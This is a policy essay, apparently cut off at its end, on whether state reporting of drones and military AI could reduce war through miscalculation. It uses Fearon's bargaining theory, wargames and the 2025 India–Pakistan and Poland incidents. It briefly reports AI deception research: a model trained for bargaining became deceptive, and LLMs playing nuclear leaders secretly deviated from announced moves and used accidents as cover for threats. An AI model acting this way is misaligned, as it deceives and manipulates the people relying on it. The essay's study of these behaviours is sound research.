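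The record for conventional deterrence is harder to interpret, because neither war began because cheap drones made attacking more attractive. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, before it was launching Shaheds. In 2026 the side with the more expensive air force attacked first, and Iran's large stock of drones failed to deter it. Saudi Arabia later threatened to retaliate if the attacks on it continued, and they did. Iran's government was under daily bombardment and its leader had just been killed, so it had little left to fear from one more enemy, which makes the failure of the Saudi threat weak evidence that drones have undermined deterrence. Both wars do show that cheap drones let a country keep up an air campaign for longer, and against more neighbours, than it could with missiles alone.

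The case that drones and AI are weakening deterrence is strongest at the regional level. Gulf states have valuable ports and refineries within Iran's reach, and they entered the war without enough cheap interceptors. A neighbour with a drone industry can afford to threaten such countries with months of damage, and their expensive missiles do not remove that threat. Nuclear-armed states with small or exposed forces also face a regional danger, because a few dozen drones could make them fear for their ability to retaliate.

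Some of this weakness may be temporary. Stephen N R reports in *Iran war's new defence lesson* that by August 2026 the United States and India were among the countries racing to build interceptors costing about $5,000. Russia's jet drones suggest that attackers will keep adapting too. An assessment of the air war over Ukraine made in May 2026 would have been badly wrong by July, and bargaining theory treats such errors as one cause of war.

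## How better information could prevent miscalculation

If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational leaders often fail to do this. Leaders may have private information about their strength or determination, and reasons to hide or distort it. Or they may agree on all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Reports could help when the problem is hidden information, but they do much less when it is mistrust. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought this a weak explanation because states can usually add money or a concession elsewhere.

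### A bargain that fails by five points

Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. State A believes its drones give it a 75% chance of winning. It expects a war to leave it with 65 on average (75 minus 10), so it rejects any settlement worth less than that. State B has jammers that A knows little about, and B puts A's chance of winning at only 50%. B expects a war to leave it with 40 on average (50 minus 10), so it would concede up to 60 to avoid one. No settlement satisfies both states, so they go to war, and the fighting destroys 20 that they could have shared.

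Now suppose B reports its jammers and A believes the report. A lowers its estimate to 60% and will settle for 50. Any division that gives A between 50 and 60 is then better for both sides than war.

More generally, let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of A's chance, *V* the value of the prize, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> the costs of war to each side. A peaceful division exists when:

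$$(p_A - p_B)\,V \le c_A + c_B$$

The left side measures how far the two states disagree, and the right side is what they would save by not fighting. If they share the same estimate, the left side is zero and there is always some deal that both prefer to war. With the prize set at 1 and a shared estimate *p*, Fearon's range of such deals runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Mutual optimism, in which each side rates its own chances higher than its rival does, narrows this range and can eliminate it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, thought that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength".

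A report does not have to be perfect to help. In the example, A is still ten points more optimistic than B after reading it, but the costs of war allow for a gap of up to twenty. If cheap drones cut the cost of war to 3 for each side, the largest gap that still allows a deal falls to six. A would then demand 57 and B would concede only 53, so the same report would no longer prevent the war. Cheap weapons therefore make good information more valuable, but the information also has to be more accurate to prevent a war.

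The formula also implies that some errors prevent war. A state that underrates its own forces asks for less than it could get. If a rival's honest report makes it more confident, it will ask for more, and although a bargain may still exist, fewer deals will be acceptable to both sides.

### Why the disagreement lasts

Fearon draws on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. A rational government that disagrees with its rival about the odds of winning a war should therefore consider whether the rival knows something it doesn't. Leaders can also disagree for less rational reasons, such as believing their own patriotic rhetoric, and war is so complicated that two competent staffs could draw different conclusions from the same information. But if the disagreement comes from private information, both governments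 would gain by sharing it, which raises the question of why they don't.

The two sides don't compare what they know because each wants a large share of the province as well as peace. B gains by claiming that poor jammers are excellent, and it may prefer to hide excellent ones because A could adapt its drones if it knew about them. Without these reasons to bluff or conceal, the two sides could do so, and the gap between 75% and 50% would close.

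In one version of Fearon's model, state B can announce anything without penalty before state A decides how much to demand. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim, and A would learn nothing from it. The announcement therefore changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. An annual return that nobody checks and that a state can falsify without penalty is much like this announcement. Fearon allows an exception where states deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances to build a reputation. Yearly reporting might create those circumstances, although a state that had filed ten honest returns could also gain a lot from a false one, because others would be more likely to believe it.

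Governments believe burdensome or risky actions more readily than words. Mobilising an army is persuasive because a state that did not intend to fight would be reluctant to do it, but it can also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Fearon's best example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. It could not just announce these advantages, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A register of Japanese ships and divisions would have left out the quality of the troops,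 which the Russians had misjudged.

Even a well-designed exchange of statements has limits. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models that bargain with each other, cites a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when both sides have private information, no voluntary procedure that makes honesty each side's best strategy can in general guarantee every deal that would benefit both. The study also found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, became deceptive when researchers trained it to get the best payoff from bargaining. That experiment was about prices rather than war, but it suggests that the incentive to mislead comes from bargaining itself and does not depend on human vanity or malice.

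Rivals also need to know more than each other's strength. A could have an exact list of B's drones and still not know how much hardship B would accept to keep the province. Fearon shows that this uncertainty can cause a war even when both sides agree on who would win.

Nobody could point to a particular war that reports had prevented. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues, in reply to Fearon, that private information and the other conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a given crisis ends in war. Gartzke compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On this view, reporting could at most make war less likely over many crises.

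### When military power is software

CNAS suggests that software makes military power harder to judge, which fits this theory well. Analysts can count launchers in satellite images, but two drones that look identical in a photograph may run very different code. One might lose its target when jammed, while the other might still find it with a camera. A software update could give the first drone this ability overnight, and a return based on counts would not show the change.

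The owner may also not know how good its own weapons are. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a weapon trained on many landscapes may perform badly in the tropics if its makers tested and adjusted it only in temperate Europe. Such faults are hard to find in peacetime because engineers cannot fully trace how the model reaches its decisions.

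In that case, neither side has the information, so "private information" is the wrong name for the problem. A government can report only what it knows, and an honest report might pass on the government's own mistaken confidence. The two sides could also interpret the same test results differently, and disclosure would not necessarily resolve that disagreement. Fearon attributes this kind of disagreement to the complexity of war rather than to secrecy.

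Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who lack better insight into AI weapons may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may even look for conflicts in which to test them. A government that overrates its rival's AI may be cautious in a crisis but spend heavily beforehand, which feeds an arms race, while one that overrates its own AI asks for too much in negotiations. Reports of realistic test results might reduce both errors, but reports that only listed AI projects could make them worse.

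### Four kinds of error

Periodic reports can best correct misjudgments about capability. The number of drones a country owns, their range and its factories' monthly output change slowly enough for a report filed once or twice a year to be useful. Performance can change faster, as it did when Russia switched to jet-powered drones.

A report of a state's capabilities can do little to stop its neighbour from misjudging its intentions. An entry for four thousand drones near a border would be the same whether their owner was planning an exercise or an invasion. The neighbour also needs notice of any exercise, with dates and places, and a quick way to ask questions if the aircraft do something unexpected. A hotline makes the answer faster but not more believable. On 18 July 1914, according to Fearon, the German foreign secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".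 Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany had the right information and discounted it, because Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing.

Autonomous weapons can also lead one government to misread another's behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an armed patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. The government across the border sees its soldiers under fire and assumes that somebody ordered the attack. A prior report could explain how much authority such a system has, but some munitions can switch between waiting for human approval and attacking on their own, so the report might not describe the mode in use that day. Once the shooting starts, only a rapid message can explain that nobody gave the order. Accidents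 that don't involve AI also require rapid messages. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly.

A government may misidentify who attacked it. A register of models and serial numbers could help investigators trace a drone's wreckage to a factory, but not to whoever launched it. An accused government can use a hotline to deny responsibility and offer evidence before the victim retaliates, but a guilty government can do the same.

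### When both sides know everything

Better information does not help if a state expects to be weaker later and cannot trust its rival's promises. Suppose the province yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for the remaining time. War still costs each side 10. B has a 70% chance of winning today, but A is building a drone factory that will cut that chance to 30% next year. Both governments know all these figures.

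If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, or 130. If it waits, A can give it at most the full 100 this year. Next year B could expect only 30 minus 10 from fighting, so A will offer it 20. B therefore gets at most 120 by waiting, so it attacks. Both sides would do better than they expect to in a war if B got 70 a year and A got 30. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep giving it 70 once A's factory is running.

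Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B fears the terms it will later have to accept without a war, not an attack by A. In this example an accurate report leads to war, because if B had not known about the factory, it would have expected its advantage to last and settled peacefully. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If even half of them did, better reporting would not prevent a large share of major wars. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligent AI and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

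A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first, but only 45% if B does. A would then attack unless it got at least 60 of the province's 100, and B would attack rather than let A have more than 55. No division is safe, even though both would prefer peace. This happens when the gain in A's chances from attacking first, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, since even the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable deals, so that bluffing and misjudgement do more harm. Mass drone forces could have this effect if the best defence is to bomb them before launch, as it may have been in the Iran war.

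Fearon argues that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength, because that removes its rival's reason to attack. A could delay the factory or cap its output. Reports could help B check that A was keeping to the limit, but the limit itself would solve the problem.

### War games with drones

Whether a mistake leads to war also depends on how people react to the first losses. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether the presence or absence of a crew could explain such different responses.

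In one wargame, 28 people with military experience played American planners in seven randomly assigned teams. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard. All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the same three that lost a crewed plane.

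The players' conversations help explain the result. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", while a colonel whose side had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

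Every team received the same background on both countries' forces, politics and diplomatic partners, so the games do not test whether better information about military strength reduces escalation. They suggest that one of the most important facts to establish after an incident is whether anyone was aboard, and a government would need to know within minutes. All the players were American, and they faced a written scenario rather than a live opponent. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), reporting on his earlier work, raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way.

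In the same report, some players offered a choice between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft chose the B-2 because its crew showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, and Lin-Greenberg explained that the crewed bomber signalled resolve and the uncrewed aircraft signalled capability. This fits Fearon's point about costly actions. If states replace crewed aircraft with drones, rivals may learn less from deployments about how far those states are willing to go.

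Milder reactions to each incident could also mean more incidents. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on his later work, summarises his view that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Governments would then need information that helps them interpret many small, ambiguous events as well as the rare crisis that approaches war.

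### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now run hundreds of simulated crises with language models in place of leaders. The results are direct evidence about software that governments are starting to use for advice, though weak evidence about how people behave.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a simple game in which each player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking a rival who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the rival attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Of 80 games between two players who could not communicate, 65% ended in war. The share rose to 81% with a third player, and to 100% when the players knew how many rounds there would be. It fell to 42.5% when they could exchange public messages.

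That drop seems to have happened because players expected to be able to talk. They could read each other's messages only from the second round, and nearly all the wars began in the first, both with and without messages. A hotline might therefore be useful even if the messages sent over it prove little. But the players had no forces to report, so the experiment tests communication rather than transparency about weapons.

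A much more detailed simulation gave less encouraging results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intended move and then secretly chose its actual one. The two matched about 70% of the time. The models could cite figures for both sides' nuclear strength but still made serious errors about each other's intentions. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game without a deadline against the other two models, even though it had the larger nuclear force. When it was losing and a deadline approached, it escalated sharply. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate this, and more data on its arsenal would not have corrected their mistake.

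Payne's game also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and only that model was told it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and twice they turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that its rival might read the accident as part of a deliberate strategy, which would give cover for real nuclear threats. A state that saw the same advantage in an accident would have a reason not to explain it over a hotline, so an agreement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons would have to penalize states that fail to report them.

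Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts upwards. Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would count against the hope that more believable statements bring peace. The evidence for this is thin, because each pairing played only one game and the results were mixed. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini, which trusted each other least, crossed the nuclear threshold on the first.

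Models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, with the options shuffled, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).

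If a defence ministry declared that it uses a particular model, rivals would therefore learn little about the advice its generals receive. The ministry itself might not know what that advice would be in a crisis. The experiment does not show whether models would make good use of a rival's report, because asking for more information was not an option.

The settings matter as well as the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day crisis among eight simulated countries, all played by one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its answers from the highest setting they tested to the lowest cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%. About 50 words of general advice, including a warning that adversaries might misinterpret its actions, cut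 it by only 8%. Each figure comes from ten runs, and Elbaum and Panter chose the model partly because its makers had done little to train it for safety. Still, a user can change these settings in seconds, and a rival would have no way of noticing.

None of these experiments compared players who had an accurate account of the other side's forces with players who had to guess. A direct test of the reporting proposal would make that comparison and add a third group whose reports might be false. If players with accurate reports fought less often than those who had to guess, but players with reports that might be false did not, the benefit would depend on verification.

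### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian fighter aircraft. Over the following days, the two nuclear-armed states attacked each other with large numbers of drones for the first time. On 10 May, they struck each other's military bases. The fighting largely stopped that day, after their directors of military operations spoke by telephone.

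The dispute began over who was responsible for the gunmen, a question that no inventory of weapons could have answered. Officials on both sides later said that India had underestimated the range of the Chinese-made PL-15 missile carried by Pakistan's fighters. An accurate report would have corrected this error, but a report limited to drones and AI would have omitted the missile. Pakistan also had good reason to keep the range secret. And because India had already decided to strike, knowing the true range would more likely have led its pilots to keep a greater distance than persuaded its government to call off the strike.

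Drone reports might have helped a little more. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, possibly to test India's air defences. If India had known the size of Pakistan's drone stock, it could have estimated how long such raids might last, but not whether they were a probe or preparation for a larger attack. The telephone line between the two armies was better suited to that question, and they used it to end the fighting.

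### Drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. Many of those Poland recovered were Gerberas, cheap drones Russia often uses as decoys. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the incursion was deliberate, while President Trump suggested it might have been a mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland and that the drones had a range of no more than 700 kilometres.

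An earlier Russian return could have given investigators a declared range to compare with that statement, though the comparison would have been uncertain because an extra fuel tank can make a drone fly further. Nobody was surprised that Russia had such drones. The disagreement was about whether it had meant to send them into Poland, and annual figures would not have settled that. Poland asked its NATO allies for consultations and did not strike back, roughly as one would expect from Lin-Greenberg's games after an incident involving uncrewed aircraft and no deaths.

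Advance notice of the drones' routes would have been more useful to Poland, but Russia could not have given it without risking a leak to Ukraine. Belarus, a Russian ally, warned Poland during the night that stray drones were approaching, and Poland's chief of staff confirmed that Poland had received the warning. Belarus could send such a warning within minutes, without disclosing what weapons it or Russia owned.

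## What a report would have to contain

Most facts about drones and military AI are harder to share than Belarus's warning to Poland. Before asking governments for a fact, the designer of a reporting form needs to know which mistake the fact would correct, how soon it would be out of date, and how useful it would be to a rival in a war. The brief lists no such facts, so anyone who wants the form has to draft it.

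### Eight facts about drones

The ratings below are rough. A state with few drones, or with all its drones at one base, would consider some of these facts more sensitive than a large power would.

| Fact | Mistake it could correct | Out of date after | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Taking a decoy or a surveillance drone for an attack drone | Months | Low |
| Number held | Misjudging how large a raid could be | A year in peace, weeks in war | Medium |
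| Range | Misjudging which cities and bases are within reach | Months | Medium |
| Payload | Misjudging the damage from one hit | Months, or hours if crews can swap warheads | Medium |
| Degree of autonomy | Taking a machine's action for a government's order | One software update | High |
| Production capacity | Misjudging how long a campaign could last | Months | Medium to high |
| Basing | Taking a routine move for preparation to attack | Hours or days | Very high |
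| Transfers | Blaming the wrong country for an attack | A year or more | Low for most sellers, higher for some buyers |

A report would have to give production rates as well as stocks, because stock figures alone can soon go out of date. Suppose one state holds 10,000 attack drones and builds 100 a month, while its rival holds 2,000 and builds 2,000 a month. If neither uses any, the rival has the larger force after just over four months. For the rest of the year, anyone relying on an annual report that gave only stocks would be wrong about which force was larger.

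Production capacity is also hard to define, because a factory's output depends on its supply of parts. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that Ukraine's domestic production still relies mostly on foreign components. A state that could build 2,000 drones a month might build almost none if a supplier stopped shipping motors. The form would need both the number of drones built in the past six months and the number the factories could build.

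A report would also have to state range and payload together, since a crew can often replace some of a drone's explosives with fuel. A state could truthfully declare a range of 700 kilometres with a full warhead and leave out that the same drone flies 1,100 with a small one. Asking for the range with the heaviest payload and with none would prevent that omission.

The reporting state should say separately whether a system can navigate, search, choose a target and attack without human control, because "autonomous" is too broad a term. One drone may navigate by itself but need a person to choose its target, while another searches by itself but waits for permission to attack.

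Where drones are based is the entry most likely to help an enemy. In the Iran war, a list of Iran's depots would have helped American and Israeli aircraft find them faster. Locations also go out of date faster than any other entry, since trucks can move drones overnight. Declaring drones by region would give neighbours a baseline without revealing exact sites, and advance notice of large movements would explain an unusual build-up better than an old list could.

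### Six facts about military AI

Military AI has no obvious unit to count. Goussac and Boulanin note that a single weapon may use it to navigate, combine sensor data and predict when parts will wear out. They exclude support work, such as health services and personnel management, from their definition. A reporting form could exclude it too, since software that sorts job applications poses little threat to a rival. Each entry would then describe one military use.

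An AI system's function, such as reading satellite images or recommending targets, is the easiest thing to report. Reporting it could correct exaggerated ideas of how much a rival relies on AI. The function changes over months or years, and governments often advertise it anyway.

A system's place in the chain from detection to attack is more informative. Software that identifies, ranks and assigns targets can make an army much faster than software that only spots vehicles and leaves the rest to people. Britain plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from hours to minutes. A rival that still expected to have hours could misjudge a crisis badly. The entry would need revision whenever engineers connected another step, and it is moderately sensitive because an enemy could learn from it which link to jam.

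A declaration that humans approve every attack can be true and still mislead. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and that the crew still believed this after the system corrected itself. The commander of a nearby ship recognised the airliner, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and did not share his view. Such a declaration would have been accurate in this case because a human had approved the attack.

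A useful entry would state how long the person approving a target usually has to decide, what that person sees, and what happens if nobody answers. It could reassure a rival who fears that machines are choosing targets alone. The time limit is very sensitive, because an enemy who knew it could present more targets than the staff could review. The rule requiring approval is much less sensitive, but a commander can change it within minutes once a war starts.

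A plain answer is more useful for nuclear command, because a government that wrongly believed its rival's machines could order a launch might treat every false alarm as the start of a war. In 2021 CNAS suggested that nuclear powers agree to keep humans in control of all launch decisions. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, finds that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain have all made some commitment of this kind. It recommends a legally binding one. CNAS thinks cheating on such an agreement would do other signatories little harm, because most of them would be promising what they already do. But it also warns that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first attack may want automatic retaliation, and may be quicker to launch on a false alarm without it.

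Even if a human makes the launch decision, AI could still interpret the radar data or advise the president, so the form would need separate answers for warning, advice, launch and the vehicles that carry the weapons. These arrangements change slowly, and a general description of them gives away little, but details of a warning system could help an enemy deceive it.

CNAS proposed that states publish their procedures for testing military AI without revealing what any system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, promoting strict reviews without sharing those of specific weapons. Openness about testing could correct a mistaken belief that a rival is rushing unsafe weapons into service, which might otherwise lead both sides to cut corners on safety. Procedures may stay the same for years, and describing them reveals little.

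A rival could use a published test procedure to improve its own testing and end up with better weapons. CNAS leaves open whether an enemy's reliable AI or its accident-prone AI is more dangerous. The answer probably depends on whether a government worries more about a peacetime accident or about losing a war. A published procedure also doesn't prove that anyone followed it for a particular weapon.

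Computing resources are the least useful of the six. A declaration could show how quickly a state might train large new models, and it would stay roughly accurate for about a year because data centres take time to build. But a drone's software runs on a small chip aboard the drone, and an army can rent computing from a company that uses the same machines to serve civilian customers. A national total would therefore overstate the military's share, while counting only the machines the army owns would understate it. The figures are only moderately sensitive, but an enemy could use the data centres' addresses as a target list.

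### Why counting works for bombers and fails for software

Wohlstetter showed in 1958 that even a count of bombers was a poor guide to deterrence, but it did help a rival estimate the most damage they could do. Bombers take years to build, and their range and bomb load change slowly. Modern combat aircraft take even longer to arrive. Goussac and Boulanin cite the American F-35, which the Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Engineers can also test physical systems with some confidence, because the same inputs and conditions produce predictable results.

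The number of drones that reach their targets is roughly the number launched, *N*, multiplied by each one's chance of getting through, *q*. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and enemy jamming leaves each with a 30% chance, so about 3,000 would arrive. If a software update that lets the drones find their targets by camera raises that chance to 70%, about 7,000 would arrive, but the state's declared total would still be 10,000. With the old software, the state would have had to buy more than 13,000 extra drones to get the same result.

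Adding *q* to the form would not solve the problem, because *q* depends on where the drones fly and whom they face as well as on the software. AI that works in one setting may fail in another. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's point that an enemy has every reason to steer the fighting towards situations not covered by the AI's training.

Goussac and Boulanin explain that the formal methods engineers use to verify hardware are difficult to apply to machine learning, so engineers rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture. Armed forces may also buy AI as a service, with the supplier continuously updating it through the cloud, so the model a defence ministry reports could be replaced within days.

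Reporting every update would make the important ones hard to find, and it could tell an enemy which weakness the engineers had just fixed. A more workable rule would require a new report only when an update changes what a system may do without a person. Letting a drone choose its own target would require a report, but training it to recognise another kind of truck would not. GC REAIM recommends fresh checks after "significant updates", and this rule would define that phrase.

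The premise that states can report the relevant facts is therefore only partly true. States can report drones, factories and rules of use fairly well, but they do not know how well the software will perform in the next war and so cannot reliably report it.

### Reporting behaviour instead of code

Several of CNAS's proposals avoid this problem by covering behavior that other states can observe without seeing a drone's code, such as whether the drone keeps its distance from a ship.

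The most ambitious proposal is an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled partly on the Soviet–American agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces, and could include advance information about deployments in disputed areas, consultations between militaries and a hotline. CNAS also draws on maritime prize law, which governed how warships and privateers treated other vessels when their captains were months from home and had to act without orders, much as an autonomous craft must when it has no radio link.

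One possible rule is that autonomous weapons never shoot first. If every state followed it and believed that the others did, no machine would start an exchange of fire. But rules of this kind fail when following them puts too much at risk. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack by the ships they stopped, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that has to wait for the enemy to shoot first may be destroyed by that shot, and its owner will accept that risk only if the drone is cheap or the crisis is mild.

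CNAS also considered using paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a craft is. These markings would be easy to fake. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath is displaying the weapons themselves, but a lamp that means "autonomous" could be put on any craft. If rivals learned to keep clear of machines that fire back automatically, a state would have a reason to put the lamp on drones that soldiers pilot remotely. Even markings used honestly can mislead, because levels of autonomy are vague and trained operators have misunderstood their own systems. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

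States could also bar autonomous systems from some areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the airspace around an airliner route. This would require very little disclosure. States would find it hardest to agree on a ban where it would be most useful, because a government that kept its drones out of disputed waters might seem to be giving up its claim to those waters. CNAS expects such bans to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

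Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) adapts these ideas to American and Chinese uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific. Shugart favours agreements about what others can observe, such as position, speed, lights, radio broadcasts and, for some craft, visible weapons. He would leave out whether a craft is under remote control and how many craft are in an area. By that standard, two of the eight drone entries would be poor subjects for an agreement, though both might still have some value in a confidential return.

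Shugart recommends starting with a declaration by the United States, coordinated with Pacific partners, followed by small changes to existing agreements with China. A fuller set of measures would include radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors and a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. He also wants a standard way to signal that an operator has lost control of a craft, which would be among the most useful messages a government could send after a near-collision.

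Either side could suspend any measure except the nuclear ban at any time. The study acknowledges that this makes the measures easier to accept but less useful in a serious crisis. It adds that governments may want to use uncrewed craft as a lower-stakes "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, which would give them a reason to suspend the measures in such a crisis.

### System cards for weapons

AI companies already publish system cards, which a defence ministry could adapt. A card sets out what a system is for, where it fails and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues, reporting on a workshop organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, propose cards as a confidence-building measure between states. A card can describe a system's abilities and limits without giving outsiders the model or enough detail to copy it. For military systems, Shoker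 and colleagues would also include the risks of people relying too much on the system, which would help other governments interpret an accident.

One example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya as a case of an autonomous weapon in combat, but experts disagreed over what it had done. A card listing the drone's modes could have established whether it was able to attack without an operator, but investigators would also have needed records from the drone or its crew to learn which mode the operator had chosen that day.

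Cards have other weaknesses. Outsiders often cannot test the model, so a government could exaggerate or understate its abilities. Companies' cards often describe a base model, while users get a version that has had further training. A military card would have to name the version in service and be replaced after each important update. Shoker and colleagues also complain that many cards are published on websites for programmers, in language that policymakers struggle to read. A diplomat with an hour to interpret an incident would need a page or two of plain text.

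GC REAIM offers the closest thing to a ready-made reporting form. It suggests eleven fields for a database of military AI capabilities. Four would apply to every system: its name and technical description, intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. Weapons would have seven more, including descriptions of their code, inputs, procurement, testing, required user training and deployment.

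The commission designed the list to help people assess the risks of using a system, so it has no fields for the number held, the range or the location. It does include the code and how it functions, which few armed forces would show to a rival. To serve as a basis for reports between adversaries, the list would need to add quantities and include less detail about internal design.

### What states already publish

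Some of this information is public, at least in the more open countries. The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, as well as approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In August 2023 the department announced its Replicator programme, which was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain said in 2025 that it would double its investment in autonomous systems. Ukrainian army units can buy directly from the state-run Brave1 marketplace, which lists more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI surveillance systems.

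A foreign analyst can learn a good deal from these sources about plans, spending and official rules, but much less about how many weapons arrived, where they went and how they performed. Goussac and Boulanin could not establish from public documents how the United States keeps its reviews thorough when it speeds up weapons purchases, and they found few details of the legal review that Ukrainian products reportedly undergo. Ukraine's system also shows why an accurate national report could be difficult to compile. If units buy their own drones, the ministry depends on them to report what they have bought, altered and lost.

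When states promise transparency, they often mean transparency to their own staff. Marijan calls this internal transparency, as opposed to external transparency towards other states. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, for instance, calls for methods and data that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. In 2015, by contrast, SIPRI suggested that states exchange their procedures for deploying weapons and describe the degree and type of human control in each. A ministry that already has written procedures would need to do little new work.

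National strategies are another possible source of information. In October 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence*, which covers the technical, legal and political questions such a strategy should address. If many governments used similar headings, readers could at least compare their policies. Marijan notes that democracies tend to be more forthcoming than authoritarian governments, so a compulsory form would probably add the least information about the states whose forces are already best known.

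### Four hard cases

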